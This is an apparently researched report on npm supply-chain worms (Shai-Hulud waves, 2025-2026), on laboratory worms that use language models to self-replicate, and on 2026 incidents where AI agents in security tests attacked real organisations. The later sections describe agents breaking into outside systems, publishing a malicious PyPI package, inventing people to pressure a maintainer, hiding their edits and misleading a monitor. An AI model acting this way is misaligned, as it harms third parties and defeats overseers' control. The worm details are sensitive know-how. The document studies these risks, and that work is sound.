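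The attackers probably knew that the worm could leave Ukraine. ESET reports that earlier in 2017 the same group had broken into another Ukrainian software company and used its private network connections to enter several financial institutions. They would therefore have understood that a worm could spread over such connections from a branch office to its headquarters abroad.

The attackers most likely meant to damage every company they could reach in Ukraine, including foreign branches, and either misjudged the damage elsewhere or did not care about it. Their worm used any password it found, and nothing in its design confined it to Ukrainian machines, so it would have stopped Maersk's ports whether or not anyone had thought about them beforehand.

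## Worms in the npm package registry, 2025 and 2026

NotPetya's attackers reached their first victims through an update from a trusted software supplier. In September 2025, a worm began spreading automatically through updates to npm packages. When it infected someone who published packages, it published infected updates to them. It stored stolen data under the name Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, and researchers have used the name for its successors too.

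The worm spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers install packages of shared code written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Most packages rely on other packages, which npm also installs, so a project can contain hundreds of packages that its developers never chose. GitHub, which runs npm, says people publish over 30,000 packages there every day.

### Spreading with stolen credentials

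A developer needs credentials to publish on npm. These often include a token, which is a long password that programs can use. Many developers keep tokens on their own computers or on build servers, which assemble and publish software automatically.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cyber-security agency, describes how the Shai-Hulud worm spread using stolen credentials. Once on a developer's machine, it searched for tokens and cloud service keys. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to the developer's other packages and published new versions of them. Anyone who installed one of these versions also ran the worm.

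No patch could have stopped the worm, because it spread without exploiting a vulnerability in npm. It published new package versions with valid credentials, and the registry accepted them as it normally would.

The worm is a borderline case because it cannot run until someone installs an infected package. But build servers install packages automatically many times a day, and developers install them as part of their ordinary work. Weaver and colleagues' looser definition, which includes programs that hide inside ordinary user activity, covers the worm.

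### The main waves

According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company learned of the first wave on 14 September 2025. It removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

A second wave followed on 24 November. npm had announced that it would revoke an older type of token on 9 December, and Eriksen's *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack* suggests that the attacker wanted to strike once more before the deadline. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) reports that this version also let the attackers control infected machines remotely.

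On 11 May 2026 attackers got into TanStack, a popular family of packages, without stealing a password. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* traces the break-in to a vulnerability in how the project's build server handled code from outsiders. The attackers needed this vulnerability only to get in, and the worm then spread to packages from Mistral AI, UiPath and others. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility, and the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day.

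Eight days later, attackers took over the account of a developer who maintained AntV, a set of tools for drawing charts. They published hundreds of infected versions in 22 minutes, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*.

The largest wave, ChainDrop, came on 4 August. It began with keyv, a data-storage package with over 150 million downloads a week. The worm spread to more than 400 other packages in under four hours, according to *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis by Likhith (2026) for the security company StepSecurity.

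On 7 September, 111 days after the AntV wave, four little-known packages carried exactly the same malicious file as that wave. Only that file had been absent in the meantime, since ChainDrop had spread a month earlier, but some reports presented its reappearance as the return of a worm that everyone had thought dead.

The next victim was Tensorlake, whose software lets developers run AI agents in isolated environments. On 8 October, attackers published an infected version of its npm package. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) that researchers detected it about 11 minutes later. At the package's normal rate of about 12,000 downloads a week, perhaps 13 people or build servers would have downloaded it in that time.

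### Packages, versions and downloads

Reports of ChainDrop's size range from about 400 to over 1,300 because some give the number of packages and others give the number of infected versions of those packages. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports over 1,300 infected versions. *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* reports 434 packages and 1,381 versions, while Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions. The worm had republished dozens of old versions of some packages, so the number of versions found depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers searched.

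Counts for the first wave probably also confuse packages with versions. CISA reported over 500 packages, but CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180 on the same day. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, which would explain both figures if CISA counted versions. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) counted 425 packages in the November wave, and *Shai-Hulud* (2025) counted over 800. Silva's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* counted 169 packages in the wave that began with TanStack.

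| Date | Wave | Packages | Infected versions | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First Shai-Hulud | 195 | Over 500 | Briefly |
| 24 November 2025 | Second Shai-Hulud | 425 to over 800 | Not given | Two counts, as above |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack and others | 169 | 373 | Silva |
| 19 May 2026 | AntV | 317 | 637 | SafeDep |
| 4 August 2026 | ChainDrop | 444 | 2,212 | Likhith |
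| 7 September 2026 | Return of the AntV file | 4 | 4 | Registry records |
| 8 October 2026 | Tensorlake | 1 | 1 | Mishcon de Reya |

Even the number of infected packages is a poor measure of how many separate thefts took place, because one stolen credential can give access to every package its owner controls. These worms therefore spread in jumps. Of the 433 packages that ChainDrop infected automatically, 385 belonged to six groups of related packages, the largest with 141. The developer account used in the AntV wave owned 547 packages, according to JFrog.

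Nobody knows how many machines ran ChainDrop. The often-reported figure of 2 billion downloads a month is the infected packages' normal total across all versions. The infected version of keyv was available for about 100 minutes. At the usual rate, people and build servers would have downloaded keyv about 1.5 million times in that period, but many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in ten separate environments, but the group could see only a small part of the Internet.

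### What a central registry can do

Every copy of an npm worm has to pass through the registry to reach its next victim, so GitHub can remove infected packages, cancel credentials and inspect new packages before anyone installs them. SQL Slammer sent copies of itself directly from one machine to another, and no organisation could stop them all.

Removing infected packages worked in every wave, but often after hours of exposure. During ChainDrop, the first public warning came at 10:17 UTC, 42 minutes after the infected keyv appeared. npm began withdrawing packages at 10:39 and had restored a clean keyv by about 11:15. The worm kept infecting other packages for two more hours, and two infected versions were still available that evening. In September, the four packages stayed up for almost four and a half hours, according to Corgea (2026). Removing a package from npm also doesn't clean the machines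 that have already installed it.

Cancelling credentials closed only some of the routes. After the first wave, GitHub planned to limit tokens to seven days and move developers to "trusted publishing", in which a build server gets a short-lived permission for each release. The attackers then attacked the build process. TanStack said that nobody had stolen its npm tokens, and in August the attackers used keyv's own release system. Both projects' infected packages carried valid certificates showing which source code they came from. Likhith points out that such a certificate "cannot prove the commit was authorized" (a commit is a change to the source code). Stolen publishing credentials also remained useful to attackers, and ChainDrop used them to spread from its first victims.

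Scanning should have been the registry's biggest advantage over the open Internet, but it missed some worm releases. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains that from 28 July 2026, npm checked each new package before anyone could install it, which usually took about five minutes. ChainDrop, a new version of the worm that was hard to recognise, got through a week later. The September file also got through, although it was an exact copy of one that researchers had published details of in May. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports Eriksen's view that a scanner should not miss such a well-known file. The Tensorlake release got past the scan too.

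GitHub says a scanner that wrongly flagged even 1 percent of legitimate packages would disrupt hundreds of releases a day, so a person checks suspected malware before the company acts. That justifies caution with unfamiliar code, but it doesn't explain why an exact copy of a known worm got through.

Two other measures look more promising because they do not depend on recognising the worm. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced an option that holds a new version until a developer approves it, which a worm with a stolen token cannot do. But developers have to switch the option on, and ChainDrop's victims had presumably not done so when the worm arrived ten weeks later.

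The other measure is to delay updates. According to GitHub, its update tool Dependabot has waited three days before suggesting a routine update since July 2026. Researchers found ChainDrop, the September packages and the Tensorlake release within hours, so projects that relied on Dependabot would have had time to avoid them. The delay protects users only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime. Security companies do this routinely, and StepSecurity's system flagged many ChainDrop packages within minutes.

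### Secrets that stay stolen

After an infected package is withdrawn, the worm's operators still have the data it sent them. GitHub warned in 2025 that attackers could keep stolen tokens and use them to start a new wave weeks or months later. Victims have to identify and replace every credential the worm might have read, including credentials for services unrelated to npm.

The first Shai-Hulud put the credentials it stole in public GitHub repositories, where anyone who found them before GitHub took the repositories down could read and use them. ChainDrop encrypted what it stole, so outsiders couldn't read it.

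The Tensorlake worm also took data from messaging apps and cryptocurrency wallets, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). A developer can cancel a stolen token in seconds, but cannot make a stolen message private again or reverse the payments that emptied a wallet.

Recent versions of the worm also add instructions to the settings of programming tools such as VS Code and Claude Code. These instructions run the worm again when someone opens the project, and CyberScoop reports that they remain after the developer deletes the infected package.

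### Deleting files as a threat

Some versions threaten to destroy data if the victim tries to stop them. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports that the November 2025 version tried to delete the user's files if it could not log in to GitHub or find any tokens to steal.

The version from May 2026 left a small program running that kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. Akamai found that if the owner cancelled the token, the program immediately wiped the owner's home directory, where most people keep their work. ChainDrop and the Tensorlake worm contained similar programs. The one in the Tensorlake worm ran whatever commands the attackers had supplied, which researchers expected to be destructive.

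Victims should normally cancel stolen credentials first. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, advises ChainDrop's victims not to do so first, because cancelling the token triggers the payload. Likhith also tells them to remove the monitor before replacing their credentials. The attackers can use the token until it is cancelled, so victims must choose between stopping the theft immediately and protecting their files.

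This also weakens one of GitHub's main powers, canceling stolen tokens in bulk, because doing so could delete files on many machines if the monitor was still running on them.

### One release or several

Trent (2026) writes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that these worms need only one break-in: "The attacker's hands come off the keyboard after the initial foothold." This is true of how they spread, since each infected machine could supply the credentials for the next step. Likhith found that ChainDrop could keep going without a server belonging to the attackers.

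However, the attackers also intervened in ChainDrop themselves, using one developer's account to change the source code of three separate projects between 9:02 and 10:25 that morning. The first infected package from another developer appeared at 9:38, three minutes after keyv. Likhith attributes it to the worm's automatic spread, but npm's scan alone usually takes about five minutes, so the attackers may have planted that package themselves with credentials they already had.

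The operators also stayed in contact with the worm. ChainDrop looked up the address of its control server in Ethereum, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can delete. Late on 4 August, Unit 42 saw the operators add a single entry that redirected every copy to new servers. The operators could also send infected machines new code to run. Defenders could not cut off this contact by seizing one web address, which often works against other malware.

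ChainDrop was written to stop only on machines set to Russian. Because this check depended on each machine's own settings, outsiders could not use it to halt the worm everywhere, as Marcus Hutchins could with WannaCry by registering one web address.

Contact with the worm let its operators collect secrets and choose what to do with each victim, but the worm could infect hundreds of packages without it. If the operators had lost interest after releasing the first infected packages, the worm could have kept stealing credentials and publishing copies until GitHub and the packages' owners stopped it. Since the source code became public in May 2026, people with no connection to the original attackers have also been able to start a new wave.

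## Laboratory worms that carry a language model, 2026

All the worms described so far entered machines by methods that their programmers had chosen in advance. In 2026, three groups of researchers built programs that use a language model to work out how to spread to each new machine, and tested them on machines they controlled.

These programs copied open-weight models, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A company that sells access to its model can cut off a customer who uses it for attacks, but it has no such control over an open-weight model running on a hijacked machine.

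### Fixed and generated attacks

A conventional worm can carry many exploits, but its author has to write or collect each one beforehand and program the worm to recognise when to use it. A worm with a language model can examine a machine, identify likely weaknesses and write an attack for them. If the attack fails, the model can read the error message and try another approach.

This matters most for mistakes particular to one organisation, such as a badly written page on its own website, because nobody publishes exploits for them. Common software flaws have catalogue numbers and often published exploits, which a worm's author can copy.

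Guan and colleagues tested their worm on both catalogued flaws and other mistakes. Averaged across machines, it correctly identified catalogued flaws in 80 percent of attempts and other mistakes in 83 percent. Its success rates in exploiting them were 52 and 55 percent. A conventional worm could have matched some of these results, since even the Morris worm guessed passwords. But the similar rates for both kinds of weakness are good evidence that the language-model worm did not depend on ready-made exploits.

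### RepliBench

Earlier research had mostly tested the separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one set of such tests, *RepliBench*, which covers four abilities: getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running outside human control.

The best model had a more than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. This standard is generous, because a model with a 7 percent chance of success on every try would meet it. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who created the tests, concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication.

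Every model failed a test that required forging identity documents to pass a customer check. Such checks are an obstacle for an AI system that rents computers, but a worm avoids them by stealing computing power. AISI also warned that a model that can do each task separately might still be unable to do them in sequence. The 2026 studies tested longer sequences, and two of them included breaking into the machines.

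### The Toronto network

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and planted at least one known type of weakness on each. The worm used an unmodified open-weight language model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers started one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days. They repeated the experiment 15 times.

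In an average run, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The copies reached an average of 5.1 generations, counting the machines infected by the original copy as the first. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8 percent of the network, but the network had 33 machines, which makes it 70 percent. They seem to have divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified.

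Individual attacks often failed. The 15 runs included 954 attempts:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack started | 954 | – |
| Correct weakness identified | 785 | 82% |
| Full control gained | 346 | 44% |
| Working copy installed | 306 | 88% |

The worm gained full control in 36 percent of its 954 attempts and produced a new copy in 32 percent. The researchers give a 44 percent success rate for exploitation over all attempts, but that figure covers only the 785 attempts in which the worm had already found the right weakness. Most failures at the exploitation stage occurred because the model chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code for it. The worm still spread because other copies tried again, and it needed about three attempts per infection.

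The 88 percent success rate for installation depended heavily on the researchers' own software. The model made frequent errors when it tried to install the worm unaided, so the researchers wrote tools that did the routine work and left the model to deal with problems. They also built a memory for the worm and a system that gave it advice about each situation. Downloading a model was therefore only a small part of the preparation, but someone who obtained the finished worm would not have to repeat that work.

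In the main experiment, all the copies used a shared pool of graphics processors that the researchers provided, so none had to run the model on an infected machine. The 15 runs therefore did not show the worm spreading for a week on stolen computing power. In a separate test of that step, the worm installed and started its own model in 22 of 32 attempts.

If defenders found and disconnected every machine running the worm's language model, the remaining copies could not plan new attacks. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have graphics processors, and copies elsewhere had to send their requests to a machine that had one. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that defenders could not stop the worm by disabling any particular group of machines because the others would carry on.

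### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the test machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Its success rate ranged from 13 of 27 attempts on one machine to 15 of 17 on another.

The researchers gave the worm a searchable library of public information about these flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of them, so the model did not discover the flaws itself. A conventional worm's author would have to turn such instructions into reliable code for each new flaw, but this worm did that itself. Guan and colleagues think a future version could use a flaw within hours of its publication. Their test supports the claim that a model can follow new instructions, but it did not measure how quickly a worm on the open Internet would find such instructions.

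The researchers withheld the worm's code, the name of the model and much of the design of the surrounding software, though they were arranging a way for vetted researchers to request access. They also chose not to add features that would hide the worm. The paper was still under peer review when it came out. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the team's own checks, which compared the worm's logs with direct inspection of the machines.

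### Copying a model to one server

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had published a simpler experiment in May. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI agent to break into a server, copy a language model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered questions.

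The table gives results for some of the models tested. The Qwen models are open-weight and come from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
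| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The often-quoted 81 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 excludes the four runs in which it refused the task. Claude installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying itself, because it had no access to its own weights, which Anthropic does not release.

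Leaving out refusals is reasonable for the Qwen models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Rewording the instructions also sometimes got around refusals. Claude's and GPT's makers control access to their models, so for those models the last column is closer to what someone using the same instructions would have experienced.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes one expert, Casanova-Mazet, as saying that the new part was the trend, in which Anthropic's models went from 6 to 81 percent within a year. Very little of that improvement was in hacking. Claude Opus 4 had already gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it usually failed afterwards, while copying the model's files or starting the model. The later versions were better at installing a large piece of software, which is ordinary technical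 work.

The servers were easy to break into. Each had no defences and one simple flaw, which exposed the login details the agent needed. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose login details this way.

### Three copies in a row

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single set of instructions. It copied itself to a server in the United States, the new copy spread to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to one in India. Each server had a different type of flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened.

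The researchers had set up each machine so that the same name led to the next target, so the agent never had to look for one. The demonstration also does not show how often such a chain would succeed. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the first copy succeeded 19 percent of the time, the second 9 percent and the third 6 percent. These rates exclude runs with refusals, and each stage started from a successful copy. If each copy got one attempt at one target, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

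Each copy of a real worm could attack more than one target. To keep spreading, each copy would have to produce more than one other on average, as with Witty. At a success rate of 33 percent, that means finding more than three suitable targets before the copy stopped working. A suitable target would be a reachable server with an exploitable flaw and a graphics processor large enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

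### Fifteen television boxes

Household devices far outnumber servers with large graphics processors, and many have poor security. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether a model could spread among these household devices. Both work for Anthropic, which published their results on 12 October.

The researchers tested different parts of the problem with different models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, they ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory, so they split the model across all 15, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. (A token here is a piece of text, typically somewhat shorter than a word, rather than an npm password.)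 At that speed, a 1,000-word answer takes about an hour.

In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, says the model's success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when it could pass notes from one generation to the next. If a worm could do this on real devices, it would get better at spreading without its author's help.

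Zhou and Freeman tested the full sequence on eight simulated Android devices, each accessible without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, completed it on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, much too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small model on each one. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

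The experiments therefore found no model that was both small enough to run on cheap devices and capable enough to spread among them. Zhou and Freeman project that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. However, the tests were simplified. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had removed some of the usual security steps.

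The unprotected entrance is realistic, because some off-brand boxes leave the factory that way. Centrum.cz reports that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, used such boxes. Running the model on the boxes would be harder than getting into them. A worm would need about 15 infected boxes for each copy of a 26-billion-parameter model. The researchers' boxes were all on one local network, but few homes have 15 television boxes, so the worm would have to connect boxes in different homes over the Internet, which would probably make the model even slower.

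### What the model costs the worm

Carrying a language model makes a worm far larger. SQL Slammer was 376 bytes long, while the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Sending the model over a 100-megabit connection takes more than two and a half hours.

Planning with a model also takes time. The Toronto worm consulted its model hundreds of times for each target and took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines. By comparison, NotPetya infected 55,000 of Maersk's computers in seven minutes. The Toronto worm's infections at first grew linearly rather than exponentially. One reason may be that its copies shared a limited pool of graphics processors, so additional copies had to wait for one.

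| Worm or experiment | What a new copy needs | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | A vulnerable database program | Doubled in less than 10 seconds |
| Guan and colleagues | A vulnerable machine and access to a graphics processor | Half of 33 machines in about five days |
| Air and colleagues | A vulnerable server with one or two large graphics processors | 30 to 60 minutes per copy, with a known target |
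| Zhou and Freeman | Cheap household devices | Estimated doubling time of days |

Stolen household devices would not provide much computing power either. *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻 on the Anthropic study, estimates that the 2 million devices in Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the model, each on a group of 15 devices. Together they would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 of the H100 processors used in data centres. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be 52,000. That would still be useful to an attacker who paid nothing for it, but each copy would run extremely slowly.

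Starting one of these worms would cost little. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a processor for the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour. Once the worm spread beyond the first machine, its victims would pay for the computing.

Guan and colleagues point out that a slower worm gives defenders more time, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve. Defenders also have to notice the worm. The Morris worm and SQL Slammer created enough load to attract attention, but a worm that infects a few machines a day might not. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is longer than one of the Toronto runs. That figure covers intruders who try to hide, and a worm that copies 119 gigabytes at a time and keeps graphics processors busy should be easier to spot, except in a company where such large transfers and heavy processor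 use are normal.

### Planted weaknesses and absent defenders

Every machine in the Toronto network was vulnerable and could reach every other machine. None had antivirus or similar software, and nobody tried to stop the worm. Guan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the open layout a worst case. They argue that the limits affect only how close their prototype is to a usable weapon, and that the experiments still show that reasoning, copying and stolen computing power can combine into a self-sustaining process.

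Whether the worm can keep spreading depends on these conditions, though. It made about 64 attempts per run and needed about three for each new copy. If only one machine in 20 had been vulnerable, and attempts on the others had taken as long, it would have needed about 60 attempts per copy. A week of attacks would then have produced about one new copy, and probably fewer, because there would have been fewer copies making attempts. Active defenders could have removed that copy before it spread further.

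The researchers can more easily defend the realism of the weaknesses, which they chose from lists of flaws and mistakes that attackers use in practice. Most real attacks exploit known problems rather than zero-days. WannaCry and NotPetya infected many machines that lacked a patch released months earlier. Inside a poorly maintained company, the share of vulnerable machines could be high enough for such a worm to spread, and patching one flaw would not protect a machine that had others.

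Harder tests give mixed results. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

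People launched all of these programs and told them to spread, so the experiments are weak evidence that an AI system would start a worm on its own initiative. Air and colleagues distinguish between whether a model can replicate and whether it would try to, and they measured only the first. They report that success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but that AISI saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. The experiments are better evidence about what could happen after a release, since people also launched the worms of 1988 to 2017.

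The Toronto worm rewrote its own code on several occasions, after a failed attempt or to get around a machine's security controls, although its instructions had not called for this. The researchers had placed their containment measures outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them. A kill switch in the code of such a worm might be missing from later copies.

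## AI agents that reached real systems during tests, 2026

In several tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations or published harmful code, although nobody had asked them to go beyond the exercise. These cases are better evidence of what an agent might do on its own initiative than the laboratory worms are.

These incidents also bear on whether a myopic agent, one with no goals beyond its current task, could do such things. If wanting to finish the task is enough to explain what an agent did, a myopic agent could have done it too. The agent's real motive could still be different, since an agent with long-term plans might also want to finish its task.

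### Three organisations' systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber-security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that these were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up company's machine and find a piece of secret information, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no Internet access, but not where it could and could not look. The machines were in fact connected to the Internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment.

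Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which the table includes.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside party's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
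| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and changed a company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application and cloud accounts | Simulated, until near the end | It recognised a real company and stopped |

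Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it found the company, which had nearly the same name. The flag it had to find was a user's name, which explains why it downloaded the user records. It is less clear why it also deleted someone's account, but it may have been trying everything the site allowed.

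The internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run with one change to the instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. This is good evidence that the model attacked other systems because it had an unfinished task and no way to end it.

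### The package on PyPI

In its exercise, Mythos 5 read in a document that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

The agent spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. For a time, it looked for money to buy a phone number so that it could get an email address. It found no money but eventually registered another way.

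The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. Anthropic now believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session ended.

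The package was released but did not copy itself, so it was not a worm. After Mythos 5 uploaded it, the package ran on machines the model had no information about, without further action by the model. A worm would have used the stolen credentials to publish more infected packages, as the npm worms did, but Mythos 5 used the credentials itself, as a human operator might.

The aim of finishing the task explains all of this, including the search for money. Mythos 5 had no reason to write a worm, because it needed only one fictional employee to install the package. The task also gave it no reason to withdraw the package afterwards.

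### Whether Mythos 5 knew

Mythos 5 writes out its reasoning before it acts. About 80 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, it wrote that a check on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

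In July Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

Experiments with the transcript had changed its view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results it had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described 1 percent of them that way.

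The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with and without added signs that the Internet was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays in both cases.

Telling the model bluntly that the server was live on the public Internet stopped it from uploading the package there, but in 22 percent of replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload it. Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch worked 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

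Mythos 5 could therefore recognise real systems, and it briefly came close to doing so. Anthropic found no proof that the model was knowingly dishonest, and tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak hints of hidden doubt. The most likely explanation is that the task biased its judgement, because accepting that PyPI was real would have meant abandoning its plan.

### A fourth incident and 481 million transcripts

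Anthropic found transcripts that its first review had missed while collecting material in August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included an incident from January. The delay of about seven months between the incident and its discovery also matters for deterrence.

The model, an early version of Opus 4.6, had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but an error in Anthropic's setup kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts it kept looking for the flag, and broke into an outside party's machine that it thought was part of the exercise. Its repeated attempts to quit suggest that it had no further use for that machine.

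Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cyber-security. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of Internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Using Claude as the reviewer may be a weakness. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also based on a Claude model, on the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The wider search did find the PyPI incident again, so it could detect at least some such cases, but it may have missed others. METR will investigate all four incidents independently.

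### A test with the Internet left on

AISI, the British institute behind RepliBench, saw similar behaviour in July in a test where it had deliberately given agents Internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

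In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI concluded that the agent had acted to complete its assigned task. OpenAI gives the same reason for GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions, which the model took while looking for a way into the simulated network to retrieve the flag. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve without going outside it. The error does not explain every case, because in other runs Mythos 5 had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

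Some of the agent's actions look more far-sighted. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to seem harmless. This concealment, which Anthropic did not find in its own four incidents, also improved the chance that the maintainer would accept the code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. It could have hoped for help with its own run, so the task is still enough to explain this. But later agents found and used the accounts, so what it left behind affected later runs.

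### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

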